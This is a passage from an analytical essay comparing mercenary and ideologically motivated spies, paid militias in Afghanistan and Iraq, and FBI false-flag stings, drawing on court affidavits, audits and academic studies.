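Müller-Enbergs points out that the dissertation does not state how many people took part, but its statistics allow an estimate. For two other comparisons, Hempel gave both a chi-squared value (χ²), which measures how far results depart from chance, and a coefficient (*C*), which is 0 when there is no link and approaches 1 as the link gets stronger. If he used the standard formula,

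*C* = √(χ² ÷ (*N* + χ²))

then the number of people, *N*, was roughly 500 to 570. With that many people, his chi-squared value of 15.85 for pressure gives a coefficient of only about 0.17. The link for personal advantage was weaker still. An officer who knew that an informer wanted some advantage therefore knew little about how he would behave.

Even this weak link may be partly circular. Felber (1985), in a thesis for the Stasi's law school, advised officers to infer an informer's true motive by comparing his stated motive with his behavior, though he warned that the answer would be provisional. An officer who does this will tend to classify punctual informers as believers, which would itself help create a link between belief and punctuality.

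Hempel also found that motives changed during service. The share of informers who gave social necessity as a main reason rose from 60.5% when they were recruited to 78% at the time of the survey, while the share who gave personal advantage fell from 27.4% to 21.6%. He credited the change to the officers' political teaching, but the informers had also had time to learn which answer their officers liked. They were East Germans reporting mostly on their own society, so the results may not apply to a foreign official who sells documents.

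### Obedience

Mercenaries are arguably easier to control because the terms are clear. The source needs the next payment, his receipts give the handler a hold over him, and he has no doctrine to quarrel over. Serov described two sellers who show how much a handler's control can vary.

One, whom he called M, worked at an important military site in Europe. He needed money and did not sympathise with the Soviet Union. At first he sold documents one at a time, when it suited him. After his handler took an interest in his family and became friendly with him, M began to supply top-secret material regularly.

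The other, D, was a gambler with heavy debts. He signed receipts and a written agreement to cooperate, but he threatened to stop unless he got large sums. He missed some meetings, came to others drunk, and once ran off in a rage. Serov thought D's documents were valuable enough to justify some risk. That made it hard for the GRU to threaten D with exposure, since exposing him would have ended the supply.

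Taking the money does not prove that a source is on the buyer's side. Time describes a Canadian police officer who accepted $30,500 from Soviet agents in Ottawa over nine months. He had told his superiors about the approach, and they had encouraged him to play along. Canada then expelled 13 Soviet diplomats.

Believers need less prompting, and Müller-Enbergs supposes that the most demanding work requires the strongest convictions. But a believer may set limits that money cannot change. Oleg Gordievsky told MI6 at the start that he would not harm his KGB colleagues in Copenhagen. Mercenaries can be hard to control too. John Walker ignored orders when he recruited his relatives.

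Neither mercenaries nor believers are clearly easier to control. Pay gives a handler something to bargain with, but the source has the advantage if he is desperate and his material is good. M and D had the same motive and behaved very differently, which fits the weak link between motive and behaviour in Hempel's survey.

### Truthfulness

A mercenary has an obvious reason to invent reports when he has nothing real to sell. In 1958 a man claiming to be an American lieutenant sold the Soviet Embassy in Paris some typewritten papers for 20,000 francs. They looked like reports on US units in West Germany, but they were an exercise for trainee typists. But a mercenary usually doesn't care what his reports lead the buyer to do. If the buyer hides which answer he wants, the source has little reason to slant them.

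A believer wants his reports to help the cause, so he may exaggerate a threat or leave out a fact that would make his side look bad. Curveball is an example, if he really lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. A believer may also protect people he likes. Müller-Enbergs found that Stasi informers were often reluctant to report on those close to them.

Asking for documents instead of opinions gives both mercenaries and believers less room to mislead, though they can still choose which papers to steal. In *The Theory and Practice of Soviet Intelligence*, former Soviet intelligence officer Alexander Orlov recalls Stalin telling his intelligence chiefs, "Don't tell me what you think, give me the facts and the source." Orlov describes some officials who gave in to offers of money and others who wanted to stop fascism, and the service wanted documents from both.

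Elyesa Bazna and Fritz Kolbe are reasonably comparable, since both supplied diplomatic papers during the Second World War but only Bazna did it for money. Both men's documents were genuine, so motive seems to matter little when a source delivers documents. In spoken or written reports, a mercenary tends to lean towards what sells and a believer towards what helps his side. Nobody has measured which of them lies more often.

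### Staying power

Taylor and Snow's list of 139 American spies gives a motive and a length of service for most of them. At first sight, believers served far longer than those who spied for money. The table groups the spies by the first motive listed for each.

| Group | People | Only one attempt | Median service | Median without single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 76 | 31 | 6 months | 2 years |
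| Ideology, as listed | 29 | 1 | 11 years | 11 years |
| Ideology, began after 1950 | 14 | 1 | 7½ years | 9 years |
| The same, after two corrections | 9 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |

More than half of the believers had begun spying by 1950, when many Western communists still admired the Soviet Union and American counterintelligence was weaker. All 76 mercenaries began later, so it is fairer to compare them with the 14 believers who also began after 1950.

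Taylor and Snow describe five of those 14 as moles, foreign agents who came to the United States and became citizens, and they are hardly comparable with an American who decides to sell secrets. The list also has Jonathan Pollard and his wife starting in 1976, although the Israelis did not recruit him until 1984. Leaving out the moles and counting the Pollards at about a year lowers the median to two years. Adding Larry Wu-tai Chin, who has no starting date in the list, would not change it.

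Among people who got past their first attempt, the believers who began after 1950 lasted no longer than the mercenaries, but nine people are too few to settle the matter. The difference is clearer at the start, where 31 of the 76 mercenaries made only one attempt. Because arrest ended so many of these careers, the figures partly measure how long spies avoided capture rather than how long they were willing to continue.

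Individual cases support neither side. Walker spied for more than 17 years for cash, and Ana Montes for more than 16 without a salary. Bazna stopped after about four months, while Kolbe was still delivering eight months after his first visit to the Americans. Jerry Whitworth wavered, but he was slow to give up the money.

The fear that a mercenary will leave for a higher bidder seems exaggerated for established sources. Ames, Walker and Robert Hanssen all stayed with Moscow, perhaps because looking for another buyer would have been dangerous. The fear makes more sense for new sources. In 1960 a US Army reservist took travel money from a Soviet officer in Paris, then went straight to French counterintelligence and offered his help. The French judged him a rogue and turned him away.

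Believers can lose their faith. Taylor and Snow note that far fewer Americans spied for ideological reasons after the early 1950s, which they attribute to revelations about Stalin and Soviet violence in Eastern Europe. The HV A responded to a similar decline by lowering its standards, and by 1979 it was accepting people who merely rejected some of their own government's policies. It also relied more on false flags, which were part of 17 of the 36 recruitments it was planning in 1986.

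Once a spy has begun, fear may keep him spying whatever his motive. Charney and Irvin describe Project Slammer, an American government study that began with interviews of 30 imprisoned spies. The spies' early excitement faded and their stress grew, but they were reluctant to stop because they feared punishment. This helps explain why established mercenaries and believers might last about equally long. A believer's main advantage is that he is less likely to fail at the first attempt.

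### Security

A mercenary has to find a buyer, collect his pay and resist spending it conspicuously. The search for a buyer is especially dangerous. At least 16 people on Taylor and Snow's list had telephoned or walked into the Soviet Embassy since 1976 to offer secrets for sale, and the FBI caught all of them. Ames found a buyer without being caught, but then spent his pay conspicuously by buying a house with cash.

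A believer who refuses pay has no extra income to hide, but his politics may attract attention. The 1969 Soviet manual barred officers from recruiting members of communist parties, because a single exposed spy could give a government an excuse to persecute the whole party. This rule excluded some of the keenest volunteers. In 1960, a Finnish communist who had helped to build underground ammunition stores brought the blueprints to the Soviet Embassy, and an officer thanked him and sent him away.

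Eagerness can also make a believer careless. In 1959 a man began posting documents, some of them valuable, to a Soviet embassy. He signed himself "Your friend Mun". GRU officers met him once and then dropped him without explanation, so he went to the Soviet mission in person, carrying more secret papers. Serov blamed the officers for leaving the man unsure whether anyone wanted his help.

No fair comparison of capture rates exists, because uncaught spies are missing from the public record. The nearest substitute is the HV A's own count of its active West German sources in December 1988. Müller-Enbergs compares it with two earlier West German estimates, the first of which was based on known cases.

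| Main reason for spying | HV A files, 1988 | West German estimate, 1960 | West German estimate, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political conviction | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Money or personal gain | 27% | 34% | 25% |
| Threats | under 1% | 43% | 70% |

The biggest differences are in ideological conviction and threats as motives. A captured spy does better in court if he says someone forced him, while an HV A officer had reason to record a source as a believer. Some of the change was probably also real, since the Stasi had used blackmail more in the 1950s and 1960s.

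Money accounts for about the same share in all three columns. If mercenaries were much easier to catch than believers, they should make up a clearly larger share of known spies than of the HV A's active sources. The figures are more than 20 years apart, so they only weakly suggest that the difference is small. Mercenaries are probably less secure than believers while they look for a buyer and when they start spending the money, but the evidence does not show which kind is safer once established as a source.

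## Buying the loyalty of warlords, tribes and militias

An army or intelligence service that pays an armed group has more people's motives to judge than a handler who pays a single spy. It usually deals with the group's leader, who decides how much of the money reaches the fighters. The group also has aims that predate the payments, such as holding a road or beating a neighbouring tribe. Rivals can make it an offer too, because everyone nearby knows that it exists. A warlord also needs money promptly to feed his men, whereas the KGB could hold money for Aldrich Ames in Moscow for years.

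### When bought loyalty ends

Suppose a group gains *g* each month by keeping to the deal, and the chance that the deal ends in any month is *p*. The deal will last 1/*p* months on average, so it is worth *g*/*p*. If switching sides would bring a one-off gain of *S*, the group stays while

*g* / *p* > *S*

| Chance that the deal ends in any month | Average length | Value of a $300 monthly gain |
|---|---|---|
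| 5% | 20 months | $6,000 |
| 10% | 10 months | $3,000 |
| 30% | 3⅓ months | $1,000 |
| 50% | 2 months | $600 |

A fighter offered $1,000 by a rival to change sides will stay if he thinks there is a 5% chance that his current pay will stop and leave if he thinks the chance is 50%, even if he has been paid in full every month. A group's loyalty can therefore fail while it is still being paid, once it expects the payments to stop.

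Each month that a group stays loyal, it gains pay, protection and control of local trade, but it also risks reprisals. If that risk outweighs the benefits, the group has a reason to leave even without a rival offer. Once paid, a lump sum buys little further loyalty unless the leader hopes for more money.

### The Ghilzai subsidies

Britain had put Shah Shuja on the Afghan throne, and its envoy in Kabul, Macnaghten, paid the Ghilzai chiefs to accept the king and keep the mountain passes open. In September 1841 Macnaghten cut the subsidies from 80,000 rupees to 40,000 during rapid inflation, according to Mughal Library's *Afghan Bribes Reduced*. The page describes these as monthly sums, which is doubtful, because Britain was paying the ruler of Herat, a whole city, only 25,000 rupees a month.

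*The Revolutions of 1841–2 in Afghanistan* (2009) describes what followed. In late September and early October, the eastern Ghilzai cut the route between Kabul and Jalalabad. Disturbances began in Kabul on 1 November, and other regions then rose. In January 1842, the Afghans destroyed the Kabul garrison after it withdrew under a treaty.

Halving a subsidy can cost the buyer more than half of the loyalty it bought, because the cut also shows that he may cut again. If the chiefs had put the monthly chance of losing the deal at 5% and now put it at 20%, its value to them fell by seven-eighths. (These percentages are invented.)

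The timing suggests that the cut set off the Ghilzai rising, but it explains the wider revolt less well. Tribes north of the Hindu Kush had been gathering to resist the British since April. *The First Year of Occupation*, an old history, also describes corrupt judges, badly behaved British agents, and a king the Afghans saw as a servant of the foreigners.

According to *Lord Auckland's Administration*, Yar Mohamed, the ruler of Herat, took British money while keeping up contacts with Persia. When the British agent refused to pay more than the usual 25,000 rupees, Yar Mohamed invited a Persian governor to join him in attacking Kandahar. Persia had been another possible patron throughout, so the refusal may have been more an excuse for the invitation than the reason for it.

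### CIA cash in Afghanistan

The first CIA team to reach Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 landed on 27 September, and its leader carried $3 million in an attaché case. Dawn's *Bush okayed cash for warlords*, reporting on a book by Bob Woodward, put the CIA's total cash spending in Afghanistan at $70 million, some of it for field hospitals.

Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Operation Enduring Payouts* said the going rate for a warlord was $100,000, and that village elders and junior commanders got far less. Some Taliban commanders took money to change sides or go home. A Washington Times report, cited by Dawn, described more than 35 commanders making bank transactions of exactly $200,000 each. The two figures may describe different payments, or the rate may have risen.

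The money worked well while the buyer and the warlords wanted the same thing. Many of the warlords were already rivals of the Taliban. American bombing made the Taliban look likely to lose, so the Taliban commanders who switched sides had little to gain by staying.

By early December, the Americans had cornered Osama bin Laden at Tora Bora, a mountain stronghold near the Pakistani border. The fullest account is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009), which the committee's majority staff wrote under John Kerry, who had run against President Bush in 2004. Fewer than 100 American commandos worked with about 2,000 men under two commanders whom the CIA had paid. One, Hazarat Ali, had once joined the Taliban. The other, Haji Zaman Ghamsharik, was a wealthy drug smuggler whom the Americans had persuaded to return from exile in France. The two men distrusted each other.

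The warlords' fighters went back down the mountain every night, so the Americans could not hold the ground they took. On the afternoon of 11 December, Ghamsharik said that al-Qaeda's men wanted to surrender and needed a 12-hour ceasefire. American headquarters suspected a trick and refused to back it, but the commandos reluctantly agreed to stop the bombing overnight. Nobody surrendered, and as many as 800 fighters may have escaped. Bin Laden walked out to Pakistan around 16 December. At about that time, Ghamsharik told reporters that his men had captured the caves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda Routed, Militias Claim, but No Bin Laden*.

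The committee's staff do not show that Ghamsharik took a bribe, and al-Qaeda may have fooled him too. The militias had other reasons to hold back. A senior CIA officer had warned Bush that they were tired, cold and "just not invested in getting bin Laden". The Americans had also begun offering money later than bin Laden. An American general recalled that bin Laden was the richest man in the area and had funded its people for years. He would still have had friends there after the Americans left.

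At Tora Bora, the CIA had more success paying for information than paying militias to fight. It gave villagers simple GPS devices and told them to press a button wherever they saw fighters or weapons. When the villagers came back for their pay, targeting officers used the coordinates for bombing runs. A villager could do this in a few minutes without fighting anyone, whereas the militias had to storm caves at 14,000 feet. But the coordinates went to the targeting officers immediately, which left little time to check them.

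The United States then found it hard to stop paying. *Consumed by corruption*, part of the Afghanistan Papers series based on official interviews, reports that officials meant the cash as a short-term tactic, but it tied them to notorious warlords for years. The CIA later gave President Hamid Karzai's office tens of millions of dollars, much of which went to warlords and politicians. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, notes that Karzai still became more independent.

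### Iraqi tribes that lacked protection

In Iraq's Anbar province, Sunni tribes tried at least four times between 2004 and 2006 to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq. Each time they agreed to defend their communities in return for American or Iraqi government pay, and each time the alliance collapsed. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012), in *Testing the Surge*, reconstructed the attempts from interviews with American and allied officers:

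- In 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe offered men as police. The Americans assigned a dozen Special Forces soldiers to help, al-Qaeda killed many of the tribesmen, and others melted away.
- In the spring of 2005, tribesmen around al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, formed the Hamza Brigade. They asked for American help and got little, and al-Qaeda drove them out by September.
- That autumn the Special Forces organised the Desert Protectors in the same area, who provided perhaps 1,000 recruits. About a third resigned when the Americans insisted that they serve away from home.
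- In late 2005, 17 tribal elders formed the Anbar People's Council. A bomb at one of its police recruitment drives killed 70 people in January, and by the end of that month al-Qaeda had killed almost half of the elders.

Biddle and colleagues conclude that at least three of the four groups collapsed because they could not withstand al-Qaeda's counterattacks. The danger of reprisals seems to have outweighed the pay, and a higher wage would have done little for an elder who expected to be murdered.

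The Desert Protectors broke up over where they would fight, but their loyalty partly outlasted the programme. Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who both worked in Anbar, point out that members later joined the local police and kept fighting al-Qaeda. They presumably drew police pay, but Lindsay and Long argue that the tribes also wanted to protect their smuggling trade across the Syrian border and win back local control.

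### The Sons of Iraq

In the autumn of 2006, a tribal leader in Anbar, Sheikh Sattar, agreed to help an American brigade in exchange for protection. The movement that followed became known as the Anbar Awakening. In June 2007 American commanders began paying similar groups across Iraq, many of them former insurgents, to guard checkpoints, buildings and neighbourhoods. Their pay is usually given as $300 a month per fighter. These groups became the Sons of Iraq, and by the end of 2007 they had about 100,000 members.

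The programme cost about $370 million, according to *Sons of Iraq Program* (2011), an audit by SIGIR, the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction. Commanders ran it as 779 separate agreements and often gave the cash to a leader in bulk. In 35 of the 98 files the auditors examined, the leader received the full estimated amount every time, with nothing deducted for absences. One brigade that made each man sign for his own pay found that only 454 of the 545 on its list turned up, which cut the bill by 17%.

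Several commanders told the auditors that leaders usually kept some of their fighters' agreed salary, which the commanders regarded as normal in Iraq. One leader received $82,800 a month for 345 men, or $240 each. If he had kept a tenth, he would have made $8,280 a month, about 38 times the $216 left for each man. A leader with that income would lose much more than his fighters if the deal ended, so his loyalty is a poor guide to theirs.

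Paying the fighters directly would have saved money and shown who was working, but it would have taken away the leader's cut, which helped the Americans buy his loyalty. It would also have meant gathering many men in one place, which was dangerous. Some units paid the leader as a sign of trust. One commander thought part of the money probably went to a local insurgent group as protection money.

### The handover to Baghdad

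The Americans began handing the programme to the Iraqi government in October 2008 and finished in April 2009. Many of the Sunni fighters distrusted the Shiite-led government. It refused to pay members through their leaders and paid them individually instead. It also promised jobs to all 95,120 registered members, a fifth of them in the security forces and the rest in other ministries.

By December 2010 the government had found or offered jobs for 42% of those still in the programme, almost all of them in the capital:

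| | Members | Jobs found or offered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad | 50,425 | 37,280 | 74% |
| Eight other provinces | 42,978 | 1,944 | 5% |

None of the 4,044 members in Anbar, where the movement began, got jobs. The government had stopped hiring a year earlier, saying it needed the men at their posts during the 2010 election and the long talks to form a cabinet. Some members who did get offers disliked them. A ministry official heard that they did not want to push brooms and preferred jobs carrying weapons and giving orders.

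The government also paid late. Of 198 monthly payments to the provinces between October 2008 and December 2010, only 42% arrived on time, though the share rose to 75% in the last four months. In June 2010 American officers received reports of men leaving their checkpoints in Anbar and Kirkuk because of the delays. They also heard anecdotal reports that small numbers were joining the insurgents, but leaders of the Sons of Iraq denied this.

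Most members stayed even when their pay was late, though. Only 1,717 people, or 1.8% of those registered, had left the programme by the end of 2010. The rule may explain this, since switching sides had become less attractive. Insurgents had been attacking the Sons of Iraq about 100 times a month in the spring of 2008 and killing about 75 of them, so few members can have expected the insurgents to welcome them. The Americans had also recorded members' names and biometric data, which would have made it risky to return to the insurgency. But staying in the programme did not prove loyalty, because a member could remain on the payroll without turning up for work, or even while helping the insurgents.

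### Pay, troops or local politics?

Violence in Iraq fell sharply in 2007. The Sons of Iraq grew that year, but President Bush also sent about 30,000 more soldiers, the "surge", and General David Petraeus moved troops out of large bases to protect civilians. Biddle and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes. They used military records of 193,264 violent incidents between 2004 and 2008 and interviews with 70 officers. In 38 areas where they could date the arrival of the Sons of Iraq, they compared the trend in violence in the three months before with the trend in the three months after.

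Violence fell faster afterwards in 24 of the 38 areas (63%). On average, the monthly decline grew from 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points of the area's peak. In the 15 areas where violence was still above half its peak, it went from rising by about 7 points a month to falling by about 11. That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because violence near a peak has plenty of room to fall anyway. Biddle and colleagues conclude that the surge and the Awakening depended on each other. The former insurgents could identify and locate their old comrades, and American troops could protect the former insurgents from reprisals.

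Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (2013), object that the study left out areas where no Sons of Iraq appeared, so it has no comparison group. They also argue that violence was already falling in eight of the 24 areas counted as supporting the study's thesis. Without those eight, only 42% of the areas studied fit the thesis. They give more credit for the decline in violence to a ceasefire that the Shiite militia leader Muqtada al-Sadr declared in August 2007. Civilian deaths dropped from 2,390 that month to 1,287 in September, although one month's change is weak evidence because a few large bombings can move the total.

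In the same exchange of letters, Lindsay and Long make the opposite complaint. They think the Awakening mattered more than Biddle and colleagues allow, and that it needed American firepower and money but no extra troops. The Albu Mahal tribe turned on al-Qaeda around al-Qaim in 2005, when there was only one Marine battalion in the area. Biddle and colleagues reply that none of the early alliances spread, and that nobody has the data to separate the effect of extra troops from that of new tactics. The timing is also disputed, since Minkov and Tikuisis re-examined the incident records in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq* and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge.

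Both sides agree that the tribes needed armed support, and the four failed alliances suggest that pay was not enough without it. How much the pay added is unknown, because Biddle and colleagues tested the effect of the Sons of Iraq's arrival but did not compare areas with different rates of pay. The American army could have made that comparison across its 779 agreements if it had recorded what each group did for its money. Only one of the 98 files that SIGIR checked contained evidence that the members had done the work.

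## Counterintelligence officers posing as foreign buyers

People who offer secrets to a foreign government by post or email often do not know who has answered. Sometimes a counterintelligence officer, whose job is to protect his own country's secrets, replies while posing as a representative of the foreign government, a tactic called a false flag.

### Why the seller cannot tell

A cautious foreign intelligence service asks for a sample, starts with a small payment and prefers hidden exchanges to meetings. FBI agents posing as foreign buyers can do the same. The seller has nobody who can vouch for the buyer, and if he phones the embassy to check, the FBI may be listening to the call.

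A seller can learn whether a buyer is real only from a test that a foreign service is more likely to pass than the police are. Suppose he thinks a reply is equally likely to come from either. If both would pay him $10,000, getting the money tells him nothing. If a foreign service would pay $100,000 half the time and the police only 5% of the time, the payment raises the chance that the buyer is real from 50% to 91%. But that result depends on the 5%, which is his own guess. Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer, reasoned much like this in 2021 and misjudged what the police would do.

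### How a sting builds a case

1. **Lead.** The FBI learns that someone has offered secrets, or once sold them.
2. **Contact.** An undercover officer replies in the name of the foreign service.
3. **Intent.** The officer gets the seller to show, in his own words, that he thinks he is helping a foreign country. American espionage law requires intent, or at least reason to believe, that the information will harm the United States or help another nation.
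4. **Payment.** The money keeps the seller talking and is evidence of his motive.
5. **Delivery.** Experts confirm that the material is secret. If the seller is anonymous, agents may also see who turns up.
6. **Arrest.** An attempt is a crime too, so no secret has to reach a foreign government.

| | Earl Pitts | Jonathan and Diana Toebbe | Jareh Dalke |
|---|---|---|---|
| First undercover contact | August 1995 | December 2020 | July 2022 |
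| FBI payments | $65,000 in seven parts | $100,000 in three parts | $16,340 in three parts |
| Price the seller asked | Left to the buyer | $5 million in all | $85,000 for the rest of his material |
| Arrest | December 1996 | October 2021 | September 2022 |
| Sentence | 27 years | 19 years 4 months (Jonathan), 21 years 10 months (Diana) | 21 years 10 months |

### Earl Pitts and the wrong room

*United States v. Earl Edwin Pitts* (Lambert, 1996), the FBI's affidavit against one of its own agents, describes a letter Pitts wrote in July 1987 to an official at the Soviet mission to the United Nations whom he mistook for a KGB officer. The official passed the letter on, and Pitts met a real KGB officer at the New York Public Library. He sold secrets until 1992.

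The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Agent Arrested in Sting as Spy for Moscow* reported that Pitts pocketed at least $224,000 from the Soviets. According to Lambert, about $124,000 of this was unexplained deposits and bill payments. The rest was a reserve of more than $100,000 that Pitts believed Moscow was holding for him but that he apparently never received.

The Soviet official later cooperated with the FBI. By 1995 Pitts had been inactive for almost three years, and the bureau wanted to confirm his earlier spying and find out what he had given away. Pitts did not answer the bureau's first letter. On 26 August the official came to his door and said a guest from Moscow was waiting in the car. Pitts met the guest, an undercover officer, an hour later. He said he had brought nothing because he wasn't expecting anyone, but he accepted $15,000.

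That December an FBI officer phoned Pitts and, without naming the place, told him to go where he had first asked to meet in 1987. Pitts went to the library but found nobody, because the FBI's man was waiting in the law section. Pitts explained afterwards that the first meeting had been in a different room. The mistake might have warned him that the buyer was false, but by correcting it he confirmed that he had been at the 1987 meeting.

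Pitts had other warnings. His wife reported him to a local FBI agent three days after the August visit, and when Pitts found out, he told the agent a false story. In November he discovered a surveillance device, but he was making deliveries again about two weeks later. He may have trusted the buyer because he recognised the man who had introduced them. He held some of the banknotes up to the light, which might have revealed a forgery but not the buyer's identity.

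Over 16 months, Pitts made 22 deliveries and was paid an average of just under $3,000 for each. They included a secret list of Russian officials, a stolen handset from a secure telephone, and his own identity badge, which was meant to help a Russian technician get into the FBI Academy.

### The Toebbes and the embassy signal

On 1 April 2020 Jonathan Toebbe mailed a package of Navy documents to a foreign government and offered to sell more. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), the FBI affidavit in the case, does not name the country. The FBI's representative there obtained the package in December, and an undercover officer wrote to Toebbe six days later.

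Toebbe, who called himself Alice, wanted $100,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. He said the payment would prove that the buyer was not "an unwelcome third party". The officer offered $10,000. Toebbe also refused to leave anything at a place the buyer chose, pointing out that an enemy who had intercepted his message would ask for that.

Toebbe then suggested a better test, a signal from the country's embassy in Washington. At the end of May 2021 the FBI placed a signal at a site associated with the country, and Toebbe wrote that he was now comfortable. The Week's *FBI sting to catch Navy spy was apparently aided* infers that the foreign government was helping the FBI. Toebbe's test could show that he was dealing with the right country, but not that it wanted to buy.

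On 26 June he went to a drop site the FBI had chosen in West Virginia. Agents watched him leave a memory card hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich while his wife, Diana, apparently acted as lookout. The card held design details of the reactors in Virginia-class submarines.

In his next letter Toebbe offered the rest of his files, bringing the total price to $5 million. He admitted that the payments so far, $10,000 and $20,000, were amounts the police would use as bait, but he was counting on them not to pay $100,000. "They may offer it," he wrote, "but they will not deliver such a large amount." Four weeks later the FBI paid him another $70,000, bringing its payments to $100,000.

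Toebbe overlooked that the police can hope to get their money back. Snyder, reporting for West Virginia's public broadcaster, writes that the government recovered $54,300, which was more than half of what it had paid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses* records that both Toebbes pleaded guilty.

### Jareh Dalke, who asked too late

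Jareh Dalke worked at the National Security Agency for less than four weeks in the summer of 2022 and printed secret documents while there. According to Shaw (2022), in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint*, Dalke said he had tried to reach his intended buyer through several public channels, including a website of Russia's SVR. Shaw does not explain how the FBI found out about these attempts. On 29 July, an undercover FBI employee emailed Dalke.

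Within two weeks, before anyone had paid him, Dalke sent excerpts from three documents and all of a fourth. NSA records showed that only one employee had printed all of them. The FBI then sent him $99.90 to test the payment address, followed by $4,818 and $11,423. Dalke thought his material was worth more and asked for $85,000, saying he owed $237,000, of which $93,000 was due very soon.

He did not ask for proof that he was dealing with the foreign government, and not with Americans, until late August. He suggested a notice on an official website or a report in its state media. By then he had handed over secrets, so learning the truth could not have saved him. In September he asked for a signal before his final delivery. The FBI said this was impossible, but he went ahead. He also had political grievances and talked about his family's roots in the supposed buyer's country, but someone with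 a large debt coming due has less time to investigate a buyer.

Toebbe haggled for months before his first delivery to the FBI, while Dalke haggled only briefly. Both received prison sentences of about twenty years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison* reports that Dalke pleaded guilty to six counts of attempted transmission.

### Nathan Laatsch, who wanted a new country

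A sting can work without money. Nathan Laatsch was a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which works to stop employees from betraying secrets. According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, the FBI began investigating him in March 2025, after he emailed a friendly government offering secrets and criticizing the Trump administration. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he left material at an agreed spot.

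Laatsch hoped for foreign citizenship in return, according to SC Media's *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt*. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. Belmore's (2026) *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* reports that he could receive a life sentence in January 2027.

ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identifies the country as Germany. The news reports do not establish how the FBI got the email, but an ally has good reason to report such an offer, because buying the secrets could damage its relationship with Washington and the offer might be an American test. Allies do not always report sellers, and Israel bought secrets from Jonathan Pollard. But someone who chooses a friendly country because it feels less like treason may be choosing the buyer most likely to report him.

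### When a sting becomes entrapment

Entrapment is a legal defence for someone the government drew into a crime. In American federal law it depends on inducement and predisposition. Inducement usually involves pressure, pleading or an extraordinary reward, and merely offering a chance to commit the crime is not enough. Predisposition means that the person was already willing to commit it. Once a defendant produces some evidence of inducement, the prosecution must prove that he was predisposed. If it does, the defence fails, even if the officers pressed him hard.

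A suspect's willingness to break the law has to come before the government's first approach. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who ordered illegal pornography after investigators had sent him mailings for more than two years. Prosecutors had not shown that he was ready to break the law before the mailings began.

Critics say that stings create offenders. The Intercept (2024), writing about an FBI operation against a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, discusses crimes that might not have happened without prodding from agents and informants. A critic could say something similar about the Toebbes. The government Jonathan wrote to apparently did not want his secrets, so his offer might have gone unanswered without the FBI. The FBI also paid him $90,000 of the $100,000 after agents had watched him make his first drop and could identify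 him.

In the FBI's defense, Jonathan Toebbe had already mailed secrets abroad, and if one country ignored him he could write to another. Dalke, in a separate case, said that he had tried several channels. The FBI also had to find out who was writing as "Alice," and by continuing after the first drop it got a list of the files he still had and more evidence about his wife, Diana.

This reply is convincing for Toebbe, Dalke and Laatsch, who all seem to have approached a foreign government before the FBI approached them. It is weaker for Pitts's conduct in 1995 and 1996, because he had stopped spying and ignored a letter before the FBI brought cash to a meeting he had not sought. Without the sting he might never have stolen the telephone handset. But his five years of selling secrets to Moscow were strong evidence of predisposition, and prosecutors also charged him over those years. All five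 defendants pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether the FBI had entrapped them.

### People stopped before they passed anything

Herbig's figures from the PERSEREC database show how often American spies fail at the start:

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 of 68 (9%) | 29 of 74 (39%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |
| Volunteers who first contacted an embassy, where the method is known | 17 of 33 (52%) | 28 of 45 (62%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |

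The first row also counts people caught without a sting, for example because a colleague reported them or because agents watching an embassy saw them go in and arrested them before they handed anything over. It leaves out some stings, such as the one against Pitts, because he had passed secrets for years before the FBI deceived him. The rise in the 1980s therefore does not measure how many false buyers the FBI was using. Herbig attributes the rise largely to young enlisted men who tried to make some money and usually failed.

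### What false buyers do to real ones

Suppose a sale would be worth $100,000 to a seller, and he would give up $2 million to avoid prison. If a share *s* of the replies he might get come from the police, selling is worthwhile only while

(1 − *s*) × $100,000 > *s* × $2,000,000

so *s* must be below about 5%. (The sums are invented.) A few false buyers could therefore spoil the market for many real ones, provided that sellers know about them and weigh the risk sensibly.

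Real buyers also have to work harder to prove themselves. An SVR officer who tries to revive a source after years of silence now has to overcome the suspicion created by the Pitts case. Even a signal from inside an embassy is less reassuring since the Toebbe case. The CIA presumably faces the same problem, because a Russian who offers to sell it secrets has to wonder whether the reply came from Russian counterintelligence.

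There is little evidence that these stings deter people. An official quoted in Reuters' *Former US NSA employee gets nearly 22 years in prison* (2024) called Dalke's sentence "a stark warning", but the remark only expresses a hope that it will deter others. Punishments after stings also vary widely. Herbig describes Jeffrey Charlton, a retired Lockheed engineer who offered Navy secrets to undercover FBI agents for $100,000 and received two years, and Brian Orr, a former Air Force computer engineer who sold satellite data to a supposed Chinese agent for $5,000 and received just over three.

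Volunteers kept approaching embassies even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the embassies. The share of volunteers who began that way fell from 62% to 45% after the 1980s, but the number who began on the internet rose from one to six, so some may simply have changed their method.

The people in these cases had unusually good reason to expect a trap. Pitts was an FBI agent, Laatsch worked on insider threats, and Toebbe cited news reports of earlier stings in his letter. Knowing the danger slowed Toebbe down but stopped none of them. The figures don't include anyone who read the same reports and decided not to write to an embassy, so they can't show whether stings deter many people or hardly any.

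## Paying spies in cryptocurrency, and how payments were traced

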